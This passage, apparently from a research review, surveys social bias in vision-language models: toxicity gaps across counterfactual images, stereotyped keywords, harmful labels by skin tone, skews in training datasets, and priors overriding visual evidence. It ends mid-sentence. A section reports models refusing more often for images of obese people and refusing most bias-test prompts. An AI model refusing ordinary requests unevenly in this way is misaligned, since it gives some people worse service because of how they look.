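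The prompt also asked for the label before the reasoning, so the models had already named a job when they began to explain it, which limited how far the reasoning could affect the answer. Chen and colleagues, who tested larger models and also asked for the answer first, similarly found that requesting a brief rationale left the overall distribution of answers largely unchanged. Neither experiment tests whether a model would be less biased if it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

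### Toxic text across 171,000 pictures

PAIRS was too small to show how often a model produces something offensive. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) used about 171,000 pictures from SocialCounterfactuals, a collection made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each counterfactual set shows the same scene of a person at work, such as a chef or a surgeon, and changes only the person's appearance.

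| Features that vary | Sets | Images per set |
|---|---|---|
| Six races and two genders | 7,936 | 12 |
| Five physical types and two genders | 5,052 | 10 |
| Five physical types and six races | 836 | 30 |

The physical types are skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed. Five open models generated text about every image: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and the small LLaVA-Gemma. The five main prompts asked for a detailed description, a backstory, a self-description in the person's voice, five keywords for the person's characteristics, and five keywords for their personality. With three random repeats, these prompts produced 12.8 million texts. Further prompts and tests brought the total to more than 57 million. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, was tested on a smaller sample because of its cost.

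Perspective API, the automatic scorer that ToViLaG also used, rated each text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Howard and colleagues then calculated the gap between the most and least toxic text in each set:

MaxToxicity = max t(a) − min t(a)

Here t(a) is the toxicity of the text about the version of the image that shows group a. Suppose a set shows the same chef in ten versions. Nine texts score 0.05, and the text about the obese man scores 0.60. MaxToxicity is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, although the average toxicity is only about 0.1. If all ten texts scored 0.60, MaxToxicity would be 0, because it measures differences between groups, not the overall level of toxicity.

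The gap was small for most sets, but the 90th percentile, which the worst tenth of sets reach or exceed, was often much higher. The next table compares two prompts on the sets that vary physical type and gender.

| Model | Description: mean | Description: 90th percentile | Characteristics: mean | Characteristics: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
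| LLaVA-13b | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Models produced little toxicity when asked for an ordinary description, even in the worst tenth of sets. Toxicity appeared mainly when a user asked for keywords about the person. BakLLaVA's 90th percentile for toxicity reached 0.49 when the keywords concerned personality.

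To interpret these scores, three of the researchers read 50 of the texts and judged whether each was offensive. Their judgements matched the automatic scores almost perfectly with 0.3 as the cutoff for toxicity. A gap of 0.42 means at least one text scored 0.42 or more. So in about one set in ten, LLaVA-7b gave at least one of the ten people keywords that a reader would probably find offensive.

MaxToxicity has some weaknesses as a measure of bias. The models choose their words partly at random, so even two texts about the same picture would differ in toxicity. Because the gap between the highest and lowest score can never be negative, a fair model would still score above zero. Larger sets also tend to produce larger gaps, because 30 texts offer more chances of an extreme score than ten. This may partly explain why the sets that vary physical type and race had the highest values. As Howard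 and colleagues note, a single gap also does not show which group received the worst text, or whether the same group receives it every time.

### Which groups drew the worst text

Howard and colleagues therefore looked at who appeared in the most toxic cases. In the sets that vary race and gender, Black people accounted for 40–50% of these cases. They appear in two of every 12 images, so their expected share by chance was about 17%. In the sets that vary physical type and gender, obese people accounted for 60–80%, compared with an expected 20%. Random variation in wording cannot explain differences this large.

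Perspective API's scoring may explain part of the result for Black people. When the researchers repeated their reading with 50 texts that explicitly called the person Black, they agreed with Perspective API less often. It had marked some harmless texts as toxic because they mentioned both the person's race and a weapon, such as one about a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster.

Some of the toxicity in text about obese people may come from blunt words for a visible feature. The models wrote both "fat", which is rude but describes the body, and "lazy", which attributes a character flaw. Howard and colleagues searched for words at least twice as frequent for one group as for the others, then asked a GPT-4 model to pick out the stereotypes. For obese Latino people, BakLLaVA's list included "lazy" and "unprofessional", and InstructBLIP's included "incompetent" and "unmotivated". When the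 models rated job performance from 1 to 10, they tended to rate obese people lower, while ratings for most other groups differed little.

The lists for other groups contained familiar stereotypes:

- "rapper", "basketball" and "jail" for Black men, and "bossy" and "sassy" for Black women
- "studious" and "reserved" for young Asian people
- "grumpy" and "curmudgeon" for old men, along with "wise"
- words about gangs and violence for tattooed men, from all the models

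LLaVA-7b also used "terrorist" as a keyword for a Middle Eastern person. Its image encoder is a version of CLIP, and *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that searching for "terrorist" with CLIP returns mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men.

These lists show which words the models used disproportionately, but a word needed only ten occurrences to qualify, and even a very rare word can reach that number in millions of texts. When the researchers checked 300 words by hand, 82% of the words the GPT-4 filter had selected were stereotypical, but the filter had found only 29% of the words that human readers marked as stereotypical.

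The pictures were also AI-generated, so the generator's own stereotypes could have affected the results. Howard and colleagues ran a partial check on 4,934 real photographs. BakLLaVA and LLaVA-7b again wrote more toxic text about Black people, but LLaVA-13b's scores were the same for Black and Asian people. These photographs were not in matched sets, and the comparison did not cover body type.

An experiment with more neutral prompts found much less stereotyping. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping in Vision-Language Models*, showed four models, including GPT-4 Turbo, 40 standardised photographs of Black and white faces and had them write 50 short stories about each person's typical day. Basketball was the only topic that all four linked more with Black people. But the models' stories about women were more alike than their stories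 about men, and the stories became more uniform as the faces looked more typical of their gender. A search for offensive words would miss this difference, because each story can be harmless by itself. The pattern was different for race, as three of the models wrote more varied stories about Black people than about white people.

### Refusals

GPT-4o had the lowest toxicity gaps in most of Howard and colleagues' comparisons, perhaps partly because it sometimes declined to answer. When asked for keywords about a person's characteristics, it refused for 4.0% of images of obese men and 5.9% of images of obese women. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.5% for every other combination of physical type and gender.

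A refusal contains nothing offensive, so it lowers the toxicity score, but it also gives people worse service because of how they look. Howard and colleagues suggest that a safety filter may have blocked toxic answers after GPT-4o wrote them, but they could not inspect the system to check.

Newer models refuse such questions far more often. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four older bias tests. Depending on the test, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 49% to 97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81% to 100%. On PAIRS, the rates were 52% for GPT-5 and 81% for Claude. Some open models also refused most of the prompts.

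To measure bias without triggering refusals, the researchers attached a face as the user's own photograph and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the 20 models they tested refused, but all of them wrote different stories for different users, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gender difference in the characters' jobs and personalities was about 15 for GPT-5 and between 21 and 48 for the open models. So even when a model declines to guess a person's job from a photograph, the photograph can still influence its output on an unrelated task.

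### The language model's contribution

To see whether the VLMs' toxicity came from their language models, Howard and colleagues tested the original language models without pictures. They replaced each picture with a sentence naming the person's social features and occupation, asked for the same five keywords, and calculated MaxToxicity as before.

The gaps in each VLM correlated with those in its language model. The correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none, ranged from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-7b. This fits the idea that many of a VLM's stereotypes come from text.

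Three of the five VLMs also had clearly larger gaps than their language models. For the sets that vary physical type and gender, the 90th-percentile gap was 0.14 higher for BakLLaVA, 0.16 higher for LLaVA-13b and 0.13 higher for LLaVA-7b. It was only 0.04 higher for InstructBLIP, and slightly lower for LLaVA-Gemma. Howard and colleagues conclude that training a VLM generally increases toxicity. But the comparison is flawed because the language models read words such as "obese", while the VLMs had to recognise the feature in a picture. An explicit label may make a model more careful, in which case some of the increase would come from the change of input rather than the extra training.

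### Instructions not to stereotype

A developer could also tell a model to avoid stereotypes. Howard and colleagues tried five such instructions with the characteristics prompt. For three of the models, the most effective instruction was placed after the question and told the model not to base its judgement on race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics. The table gives its effect on the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity, again for physical type and gender.

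| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13b | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The instruction roughly halved the figure for three models, barely changed it for BakLLaVA and worsened it for LLaVA-Gemma. All five instructions increased LLaVA-Gemma's toxicity gap. It is the smallest of the models, and Howard and colleagues suggest it may be less able to follow several instructions at once.

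Small differences in wording and task also changed the results. A general statement that people should not be judged by their appearance, placed before the question, worked best for BakLLaVA. It reduced the model's 90th percentile by 0.07 for characteristics and 0.30 for personality, but raised it by 0.05 for ordinary descriptions. Developers relying on such an instruction would need to test it separately for each model and kind of request.

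### Harmful labels and skin tone

The most degrading errors appeared in a test of image-text matching that Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They cropped faces from Casual Conversations, Meta's collection of more than 70,000 videos of people who agreed to take part. Several versions of CLIP, as well as BLIP-2, then matched each face against the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and two added labels for humans, "people" and "face".

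Twenty of the labels counted as harmful: "pig", "cockroach" and 18 kinds of ape and monkey. A result was harmful if most of the five best-matching labels came from this group. On average across the models, 72.9% of faces with the darkest skin tone and 21.6% of those with lighter skin got a harmful result. For BLIP-2 the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%.

Hazirbas and colleagues summarise the difference as four to seven times, but their figures give ratios of about 3.4 and 6.6. They also argue that BLIP-2 has a worse disparity than CLIP although it performs better on standard tests. That is true of the ratio, but BLIP-2 gave harmful labels to both groups, including people with dark skin, less often than the models did on average. Its gap of 38 percentage points was also smaller than the average gap of 51.

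The design of the test inflates all of these rates. Only two labels simply name a human, so at least three of the top five must name something else, even if the model recognises the face perfectly. Monkeys and apes have faces, unlike most of the objects in ImageNet, and that alone could raise their rank. Adding more labels for people would probably lead to far fewer harmful results. But the same labels were used for everyone, so the limited choice does not explain why people with darker skin received the harmful ones so much more often.

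Other differences between the videos might explain some of the association with skin tone. Part of the collection comes from seven countries, and skin tone could vary with the camera, lighting or country. The researchers did not use matched images that differ only in skin tone. However, 245 of 5,566 people received harmful labels in every one of their videos.

Whether women or men received more harmful labels depended on the model. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. Larger versions of CLIP did not consistently make more or fewer of these errors, but they assigned the harmful labels with more confidence. Face masks, glasses and beards considerably reduced the rate of harmful labels, which suggests that the models were responding to the mouth, nose and eyes.

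## What in the training data produces these associations?

A model can learn an association from its training data in at least four ways. Some groups appear more often than others beside certain objects. Captioners guess at things the picture doesn't show. They also mention what seems unusual and leave out what seems normal, so they may name a Black person's race but not a white person's. Finally, text collected from the web includes insults and pornography.

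### Who appears with what

*Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) sorted the training images in COCO by gender, using the words in their captions. An image counted as male if its five captions contained masculine words and no feminine ones, and as female if the reverse was true. This gave 30,541 male images and 11,781 female ones, and left about 76,000 unlabelled. When the researchers grouped the captions by topic, men were over-represented in sports, and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks.

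Skin tone is even more unevenly represented. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) paid crowdworkers to record the apparent gender and skin tone of 28,315 people in COCO's validation images. Lighter-skinned people were 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people, and only 226 of the 15,762 images were of darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people also appeared more often with furniture and other indoor objects, and darker-skinned people more often outdoors and with vehicles. A model trained on these images can learn to treat a sofa as weak evidence of light skin, even if no single photograph stereotypes anyone.

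### From an uneven dataset to a wrong word

Suppose 70% of the training captions about kitchens say "woman" and 30% say "man", and the model is given a kitchen picture in which the person is too far away for anyone to tell their gender. Training penalises a captioning model by −log p for each correct word, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Over many such pictures, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.7, which only matches the proportion in its data.

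The skew grows when the model chooses a word. If 70% of the people in the training data's kitchen pictures are women, a model that always picks the likelier word writes "woman" whenever the person's gender is unclear. Women's share then rises from 70% in the data to 100% in those captions, which is a simple form of bias amplification. The model is wrong about 30% of these people, all of them men. Choosing at random with 70:30 odds would preserve the original proportions but get 42% of the people wrong.

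Visual evidence helps only if it is strong enough. Suppose the person's outline is now just visible, and it is twice as likely to occur in a picture of a man as in a picture of a woman. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the starting probabilities:

P(woman | outline) = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 0.54

"Woman" is still the more likely answer, at 54%, although the person's visible appearance points to a man. The answer would change only if the evidence favoured "man" by more than 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1.

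The calculation is correct. If new pictures resemble the training pictures, "woman" is the best guess, and a model that ignored the kitchen would make more errors overall, so training doesn't remove the association. But the model will mislabel some men in kitchens as women, and will do so more often if it is used somewhere with a different mix of people. Real models don't do this calculation explicitly, and they may give the kitchen more or less weight than Bayes' rule would.

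### How much the surroundings reveal

Smith and colleagues measured how much gender information remains in COCO without the obvious clues. They replaced gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, such as "person" for "man", and trained a text classifier to guess the gender label. They also covered the rectangle around each person with black pixels and trained an image classifier on the rest of each image.

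They scored both classifiers by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen male image a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen female image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Because each comparison uses one male and one female image, a classifier cannot raise its AUC just by answering "male" more often.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
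|---|---|
| Images with the people blacked out | 63.4% |
| Complete images | 71.9% |
| Gender-neutralised captions | 78.0% |

The classifier still ranked about 63 pairs in 100 correctly when the people in the images were blacked out. Some of the information it used may come from the black rectangles, which preserve each person's position and rough size, and the rest has to come from the surroundings.

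The caption result is harder to interpret because a neutralised caption can still mention a dress or a beard, which describes the person and involves no stereotype. The labels also came from the captions, so if a captioner wrote "man" because of a skateboard, the classifier is scored as correct for making the same guess.

### Guesses that become labels

*REVISE* (2020), a tool for measuring bias in image datasets, was used to look for cases where annotators had guessed a person's gender. It treated gender as unlikely to be identifiable if the person was very small or if face-detection software found no face. Annotators had labelled the person male in 77% of these COCO images, most disproportionately on sports fields and in parks. *REVISE* concludes that annotators default to "male" and take cues from the scene.

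Annotators probably guess from the scene, but the 77% doesn't show how often. Smith and colleagues found that 72% of all COCO images with a clear label are male, so correct labels would also have produced a large male majority. When a face was hidden, annotators may also have used the person's other visible features.

These associations are easier to see in individual captions. Besides an imagined workplace scolding, van Miltenburg found that Flickr30K annotators guessed at ethnicity, events, goals, relationships and jobs. They called people sitting in a gym spectators at a game, a man in a workshop a graphics designer, and older people near children their parents. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same habit among Dutch and German annotators, who often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother. One German annotator described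 two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

Collecting five captions for each image dilutes an unusual guess, like the one about the stewards, but not a guess that most people share. For one photograph, English, Dutch and German annotators all suggested that the woman was a grandmother. Van Miltenburg worries that stereotypes may be common enough to make the captions consistently biased, in which case they will be as reliable a pattern in a model's training data as any fact about the picture.

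### What captions leave out

People rarely write down what they expect their readers to assume. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call the result reporting bias. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind a field. In an older, text-only example, the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", so a model that treated word frequency as event frequency would rank murder as more common than breathing.

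Kamath and colleagues searched training datasets for four kinds of information that captioners tend to omit, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a web dataset of two billion image-caption pairs, use negation to describe something about the picture. The figure is also 0.1% for COCO and 3.2% for the training data of Molmo, a more recent open model. Larger datasets did not fix these omissions, but giving annotators more specific instructions helped.

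Their tests covered reasoning skills such as counting, not stereotypes, but the shortage of negation probably matters for stereotypes too. People rarely write in a caption that a person's job is unclear or that nobody is holding a weapon, so a model trained on captions has few examples of such statements to learn from.

Captioners mention some features, such as race, more often for one group than for another. Zhao and colleagues estimate that COCO's annotators used a racial descriptor for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black, an 18-fold difference. When annotators did describe someone as white, about a quarter of the captions also mentioned a person of another race.

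CLIP shows traces of the same pattern. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" matched pictures of white faces in three datasets. The phrase without race matched better for 51%, 54% and 33% of the faces, which is too few to show that CLIP firmly treats white as the default. In two of the datasets, though, the neutral phrase was the better match significantly less often for the other groups.

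### Do captioning models repeat the words?

Zhao and colleagues also searched COCO's training captions, which paid annotators had written, for profane words from a list. They found 1,691 instances, in 0.40% of the sentences, including racial slurs and sexist and homophobic language.

The researchers then trained six captioning models on COCO. FC, Att2in and DiscCap are older designs, while Transformer, AoANet and Oscar are based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

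Transformer was the only model to use racial descriptors, which appeared in two captions. It used cultural descriptors such as "Mexican" in another 12. For 10 of these 14 images, no human caption contained a racial or cultural descriptor. In one case, the model described a crowded farmers' market as a street scene with a Mexican restaurant. All three newer models produced some offensive language, but apparently no slurs.

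These are tiny numbers for models that captioned nearly 11,000 images. Rarity in the training data is one explanation, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it can't be the only one. "Japanese" appears 69 times in the training captions but never in AoANet's output, while "soaked" appears 61 times in the captions and six times in the output. Another possible reason is that a picture usually shows whether something is soaked but often not whether it is Japanese.

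Zhao and colleagues worried that newer captioning systems would repeat more of their training text. All six models in their study learned from COCO's training captions, fewer than half a million sentences written for the dataset, and Oscar also learned from a public collection of image-text pairs. Later models learned from hundreds of millions of captions that nobody had commissioned or checked.

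### Offensive and pornographic web text

CLIP's training data are private. The best-studied substitute is LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million web images with their alt-text. Its makers released it in 2021 so that others could build open versions of CLIP.

In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed ordinary words into the dataset's search page and received pornography, including images of rape, for "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina", among others. To check whether the search software was responsible, they also took every image-text pair whose caption contained a given word and counted how many had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun".

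These percentages may be too high, because a simple text match for "hot" would also catch "photo" and "hotel". LAION's automatic filter had rated 79% of the flagged "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the filter was unreliable, but false matches could explain part of the disagreement. The search results don't have this problem, but they don't provide a rate.

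In a follow-up study, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with the larger LAION-2B-en by running a sample of 16 million captions through an automatic detector of hateful, targeted and aggressive text. The detector flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a difference of about five captions in every 10,000. They describe the increase as 12%, a cautious figure that allows for sampling error. Dividing one rate by the other gives an increase of 15%.

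The detector makes its own errors. It scored one of the printed examples, a political headline claiming that government spending will go to illegal immigrants, as 90% likely to be hateful. Some readers would agree, and others would call the headline ordinary partisan hostility.

A model learns what each word occurs with, so a low overall rate of sexual captions, such as 0.3%, is misleading. If even a tenth of the captions containing "Latina" are sexual, the model learns to associate the word with sexual content, however little of it the rest of the dataset contains.

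Filtering out explicit images doesn't remove every hateful caption. Among images that LAION's filter rated safe, 0.24% still had captions that the detector considered probably hateful, compared with about 6% of the images rated unsafe. Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures with captions describing sexual violence against women. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations, so it can learn a sensitive association even when the picture itself is harmless.

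### Who appears in web-scale data

Searching captions for words such as "she" gives only a rough idea of who is in the pictures, because most alt-text contains little information about the people shown. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the images instead. They used a detector to find people and three VLMs to label a sample by apparent gender and race. They then trained classifiers on the cases where the models' labels matched (with a partial exception for groups of mixed gender) and used the classifiers to label nearly 200 million people.

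About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear racial label. On a test set of 648 images, human annotators agreed with each other on race only moderately often, and the race classifier agreed with them almost as often.

Girrbach and colleagues selected images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared the people in them with the people in the whole dataset.

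| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as their overall share would predict. Hamidieh and colleagues, who found that CLIP associates "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men, had suspected that data like these were the cause. However, a crime word in a caption doesn't necessarily mean that the person shown is accused of a crime. The person may be a victim, a police officer or an actor. Training a model to match images with captions doesn't teach it to distinguish these roles unless doing so helps it find the right caption.

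Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, examined about 80,000 faces from the 2024 re-release of an even larger LAION dataset. White people, men and people aged 20 to 39 were again over-represented. Women were over-represented among younger faces and men among older ones, with the shift occurring at about age 30 or 40, depending on the software.

The researchers also classified facial expressions. They measured each association on a scale where 0 means that two features are independent and 1 means that they overlap as much as possible. The value for men and anger was 0.42. If 60% of the faces are male, then about 77% of the angry faces are male (0.60 + 0.42 × 0.40).

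Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a narrow range for this value, 0.40 to 0.43, but it accounts only for sampling error. The expression classifier is right about two-thirds of the time on its standard test. If it tends to mislabel neutral male faces as angry, a larger sample would not correct that. The finding could therefore reflect the dataset, the classifier, or both.

### Do skews in the data predict bias in the model?

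Girrbach and colleagues could test this directly because several public versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-400M. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they measured the skew in the dataset and in the model. For the dataset, they took the images that showed only men or only women and had the word in their captions, and calculated the proportion that showed women. The model's skew was the difference between the word's average cosine similarity to images of women and to images of men, adjusted for the spread of the similarities.

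The two were closely correlated, with a coefficient between 0.75 and 0.84 depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used to probe the model. A straight line can therefore account for 57% to 71% of the variation between words (R², the square of the correlation). Results were similar across 12 CLIP models but weaker for a different word list with more general terms. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

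Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be linearly predicted from the data. That figure is an R², which measures how closely the model's bias follows a straight-line relationship with the skew in the data. It doesn't measure how much of the bias the data caused, or how much would disappear if the data were balanced. If a model doubled every skew in its training data, a straight line would fit perfectly and R² would be 100%, although half of the model's bias would be amplification.

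The labels could also inflate the agreement. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The classifier is a fine-tuned image encoder of the same general type as CLIP. If both models infer gender from context in the same way, the measured skew in the dataset partly reflects that shared tendency.

Even so, a correlation this strong across thousands of words would be very hard to explain if the training data had little to do with the bias. The correlation doesn't show how the data produces the bias, though. A word may pick up a gender association from the pictures beside it or from other words that often appear with it, and captioners' guesses would produce the same numbers as real differences in who does what. The correlation also concerns only CLIP's embeddings, which are one part of a model that writes descriptions.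 *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) follows bias one step further, from the embeddings to search results, but acknowledges that its own comparison "does not fully establish causality".

### More data, different data and filtered data

Comparing models trained on different datasets comes closer to an experiment. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested two such models on portraits, with "human being" and "criminal" among eight possible labels. The model trained on LAION-400M labelled 14% of Black men "criminal", and the one trained on LAION-2B-en labelled 77.4%. For Black women, the figure rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

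Counting only the top label exaggerates the change, since a small shift in probability can alter which label ranks first. But the average probability of "criminal" for Black men also rose, from 0.22 to 0.65. It seems unlikely that five more hateful captions per 10,000 caused this rise on their own. The larger dataset also differed in other ways, including a looser test of whether image and text matched.

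Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of size in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs, drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them, and trained models on each of the three datasets for the same total number of examples. The extra data had no effect on the association between gender and occupation. The kitchen example would lead us to expect this, because a random sample of the captions keeps the 70:30 split whatever its size. The mixture of the data matters rather than the amount, so the jump in "criminal" labels probably came from something other than scale.

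*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associated different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The training dataset predicted the strength of these associations better than any other factor in the study, and the model's architecture made little difference.

They also found stronger associations in models whose training data had gone through sophisticated quality filters. Their regression pools tests about race, gender and age with tests of harmless preferences, such as flowers over insects, so the size of the effect on associations about people is uncertain.

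Filtering looks better in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested 194 models on tasks with misleading context, such as recognising a pickup truck pasted onto a city street. The score was accuracy on the worst-performing combination of car, background and nearby object. Models trained on a curated dataset of 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on unfiltered web data of similar size.

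Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, but the averages cover different model designs, and the curated dataset had also gone through an extra step, dataset reinforcement. When only the dataset varied, curated and larger datasets still tended to do better.

Both findings can be right, because a filter can improve a model's recognition of trucks while strengthening its associations about people. Many filters use a VLM to score how well each image fits its text, then discard the pairs with low scores. If that VLM already associates nurses with women, it may give a photograph of a male nurse a lower score and remove it. LAION-400M's makers used this kind of filter, keeping only image-text pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.3. The open models trained on LAION-400M therefore learned from images that CLIP's associations had helped to select.

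## Why do models follow the association when the picture contradicts it?

When a picture is unclear, as with the distant figure in the kitchen, a model must rely mostly on what usually appears in its training data. Errors on clear pictures are harder to explain. In 2025, leading models almost always reported that a dog with five legs had four, although people can count the legs correctly after a two-second look.

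As in the kitchen example, Bayes' rule explains part of this, because a strong expectation can outweigh the evidence in the picture. If a model has learned that four-legged dogs outnumber five-legged ones by a million to one, the picture must fit "five" more than a million times better than "four" to change the answer. A sharp photograph of a five-legged dog should provide that much evidence, so a model that still answers "four" has either lost some of the evidence or given its expectation too much weight.

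The image encoder may not register the extra leg. The language model may rely on what it has read about dogs. Or the encoder may register the leg but the language model may not use that detail. To find out which, researchers change the picture while keeping the question the same, remove all or part of the picture, and examine the model's internal vectors at different stages.

### Green tomatoes

A model that says a banana is yellow may be relying on the picture or on a learned association between bananas and yellow. Malik and Johansson (2022), in *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, designed an early test to separate the two. They found one photograph each of 109 everyday objects in an unusual colour, such as a green tomato, and had three models fill in the missing word in sentences such as "The color of this tomato is …".

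Two of the models, LXMERT and FLAVA, got 72% and 74% right when the colours were typical. When the colours were unusual, FLAVA still got 69% right, but LXMERT got only 11%. Even when the picture was completely black, LXMERT named the object's typical colour 69% of the time, while FLAVA usually answered "black".

The researchers also tested gender, using 50 sentences about activities, each paired with one picture of a man and one of a woman. Given an all-black image instead, FLAVA chose a male word for 84% of the stereotypically male activities. When the picture showed a woman, it chose a male word for 32% of those activities and 10% of the neutral ones. The picture therefore usually overrode the stereotype, but not always. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 21 sentences.

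### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to test five commercial models: Gemini-2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, changed details in brand logos and flags, and altered chess positions and game boards. They also changed well-known optical illusions so that the correct answer was reversed, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

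All five models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

| Subject | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | 2.3% |
| Logos | 6.1% |
| Flags | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
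| Optical illusions | 50.9% |

The overall average overstates the models' accuracy because it includes the illusion questions. These had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and some of the illusions were unaltered. Without the illusion set, the average falls to 11.4%.

The models were right only about 25% of the time when asked yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures, such as whether an animal had four legs. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the models were favouring the familiar answer, not just counting badly.

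The background contributed to the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed it, accuracy rose to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. When they instead wrote the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a four-striped logo, accuracy fell to 12.6%. The name is no evidence of how many stripes the picture shows, so it probably strengthened the association with the familiar answer.

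An expectation can also come from the picture itself. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the models could not have memorised them. Yet 43% of the answers about the odd cell matched the pattern of the cells around it.

Accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning, then fell when they reasoned for longer. o3 answered 36% of the questions without any reasoning. Given tools to crop and enlarge pictures, o4-mini used them on 30% of the questions and got about half of those right. The tools may not fully explain this accuracy, since o4-mini chose when to use them and may have chosen easier questions.

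In a later test, GPT-5 scored 30.72% and Grok-4 scored 17.71%. More than half of GPT-5's lead over o4-mini came from the chess pieces, where it scored 85%, but it still got fewer than 5% of the altered animals right. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may not apply to newer ones.

None of these tests involves a social stereotype, but they can show clearly when an expectation has overridden visible evidence, because the number of legs in a picture has a definite answer. A person's job often can't be determined from a picture.

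### Missing companions and invented objects

Objects also create expectations about what else should be in a picture. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, developed an automatic way to find these associations. For a target object such as a fire hydrant, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists objects and background features that often appear with the target, such as a road. Further questions filter out parts of the target itself and features that would be hard to detect.
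2. An object detector scores a large collection of photographs for each of these companions, and SpurLens ranks the photographs by score.
3. The model being tested says whether it sees the target in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. It answers three versions of the question for each photograph.
4. SpurLens calculates the difference in "yes" answers between the two ends, and selects the companion with the largest difference.

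The same procedure measures two kinds of error. Photographs that contain the target show how far recognition depends on the companion, and photographs without the target show how far the companion causes hallucinations:

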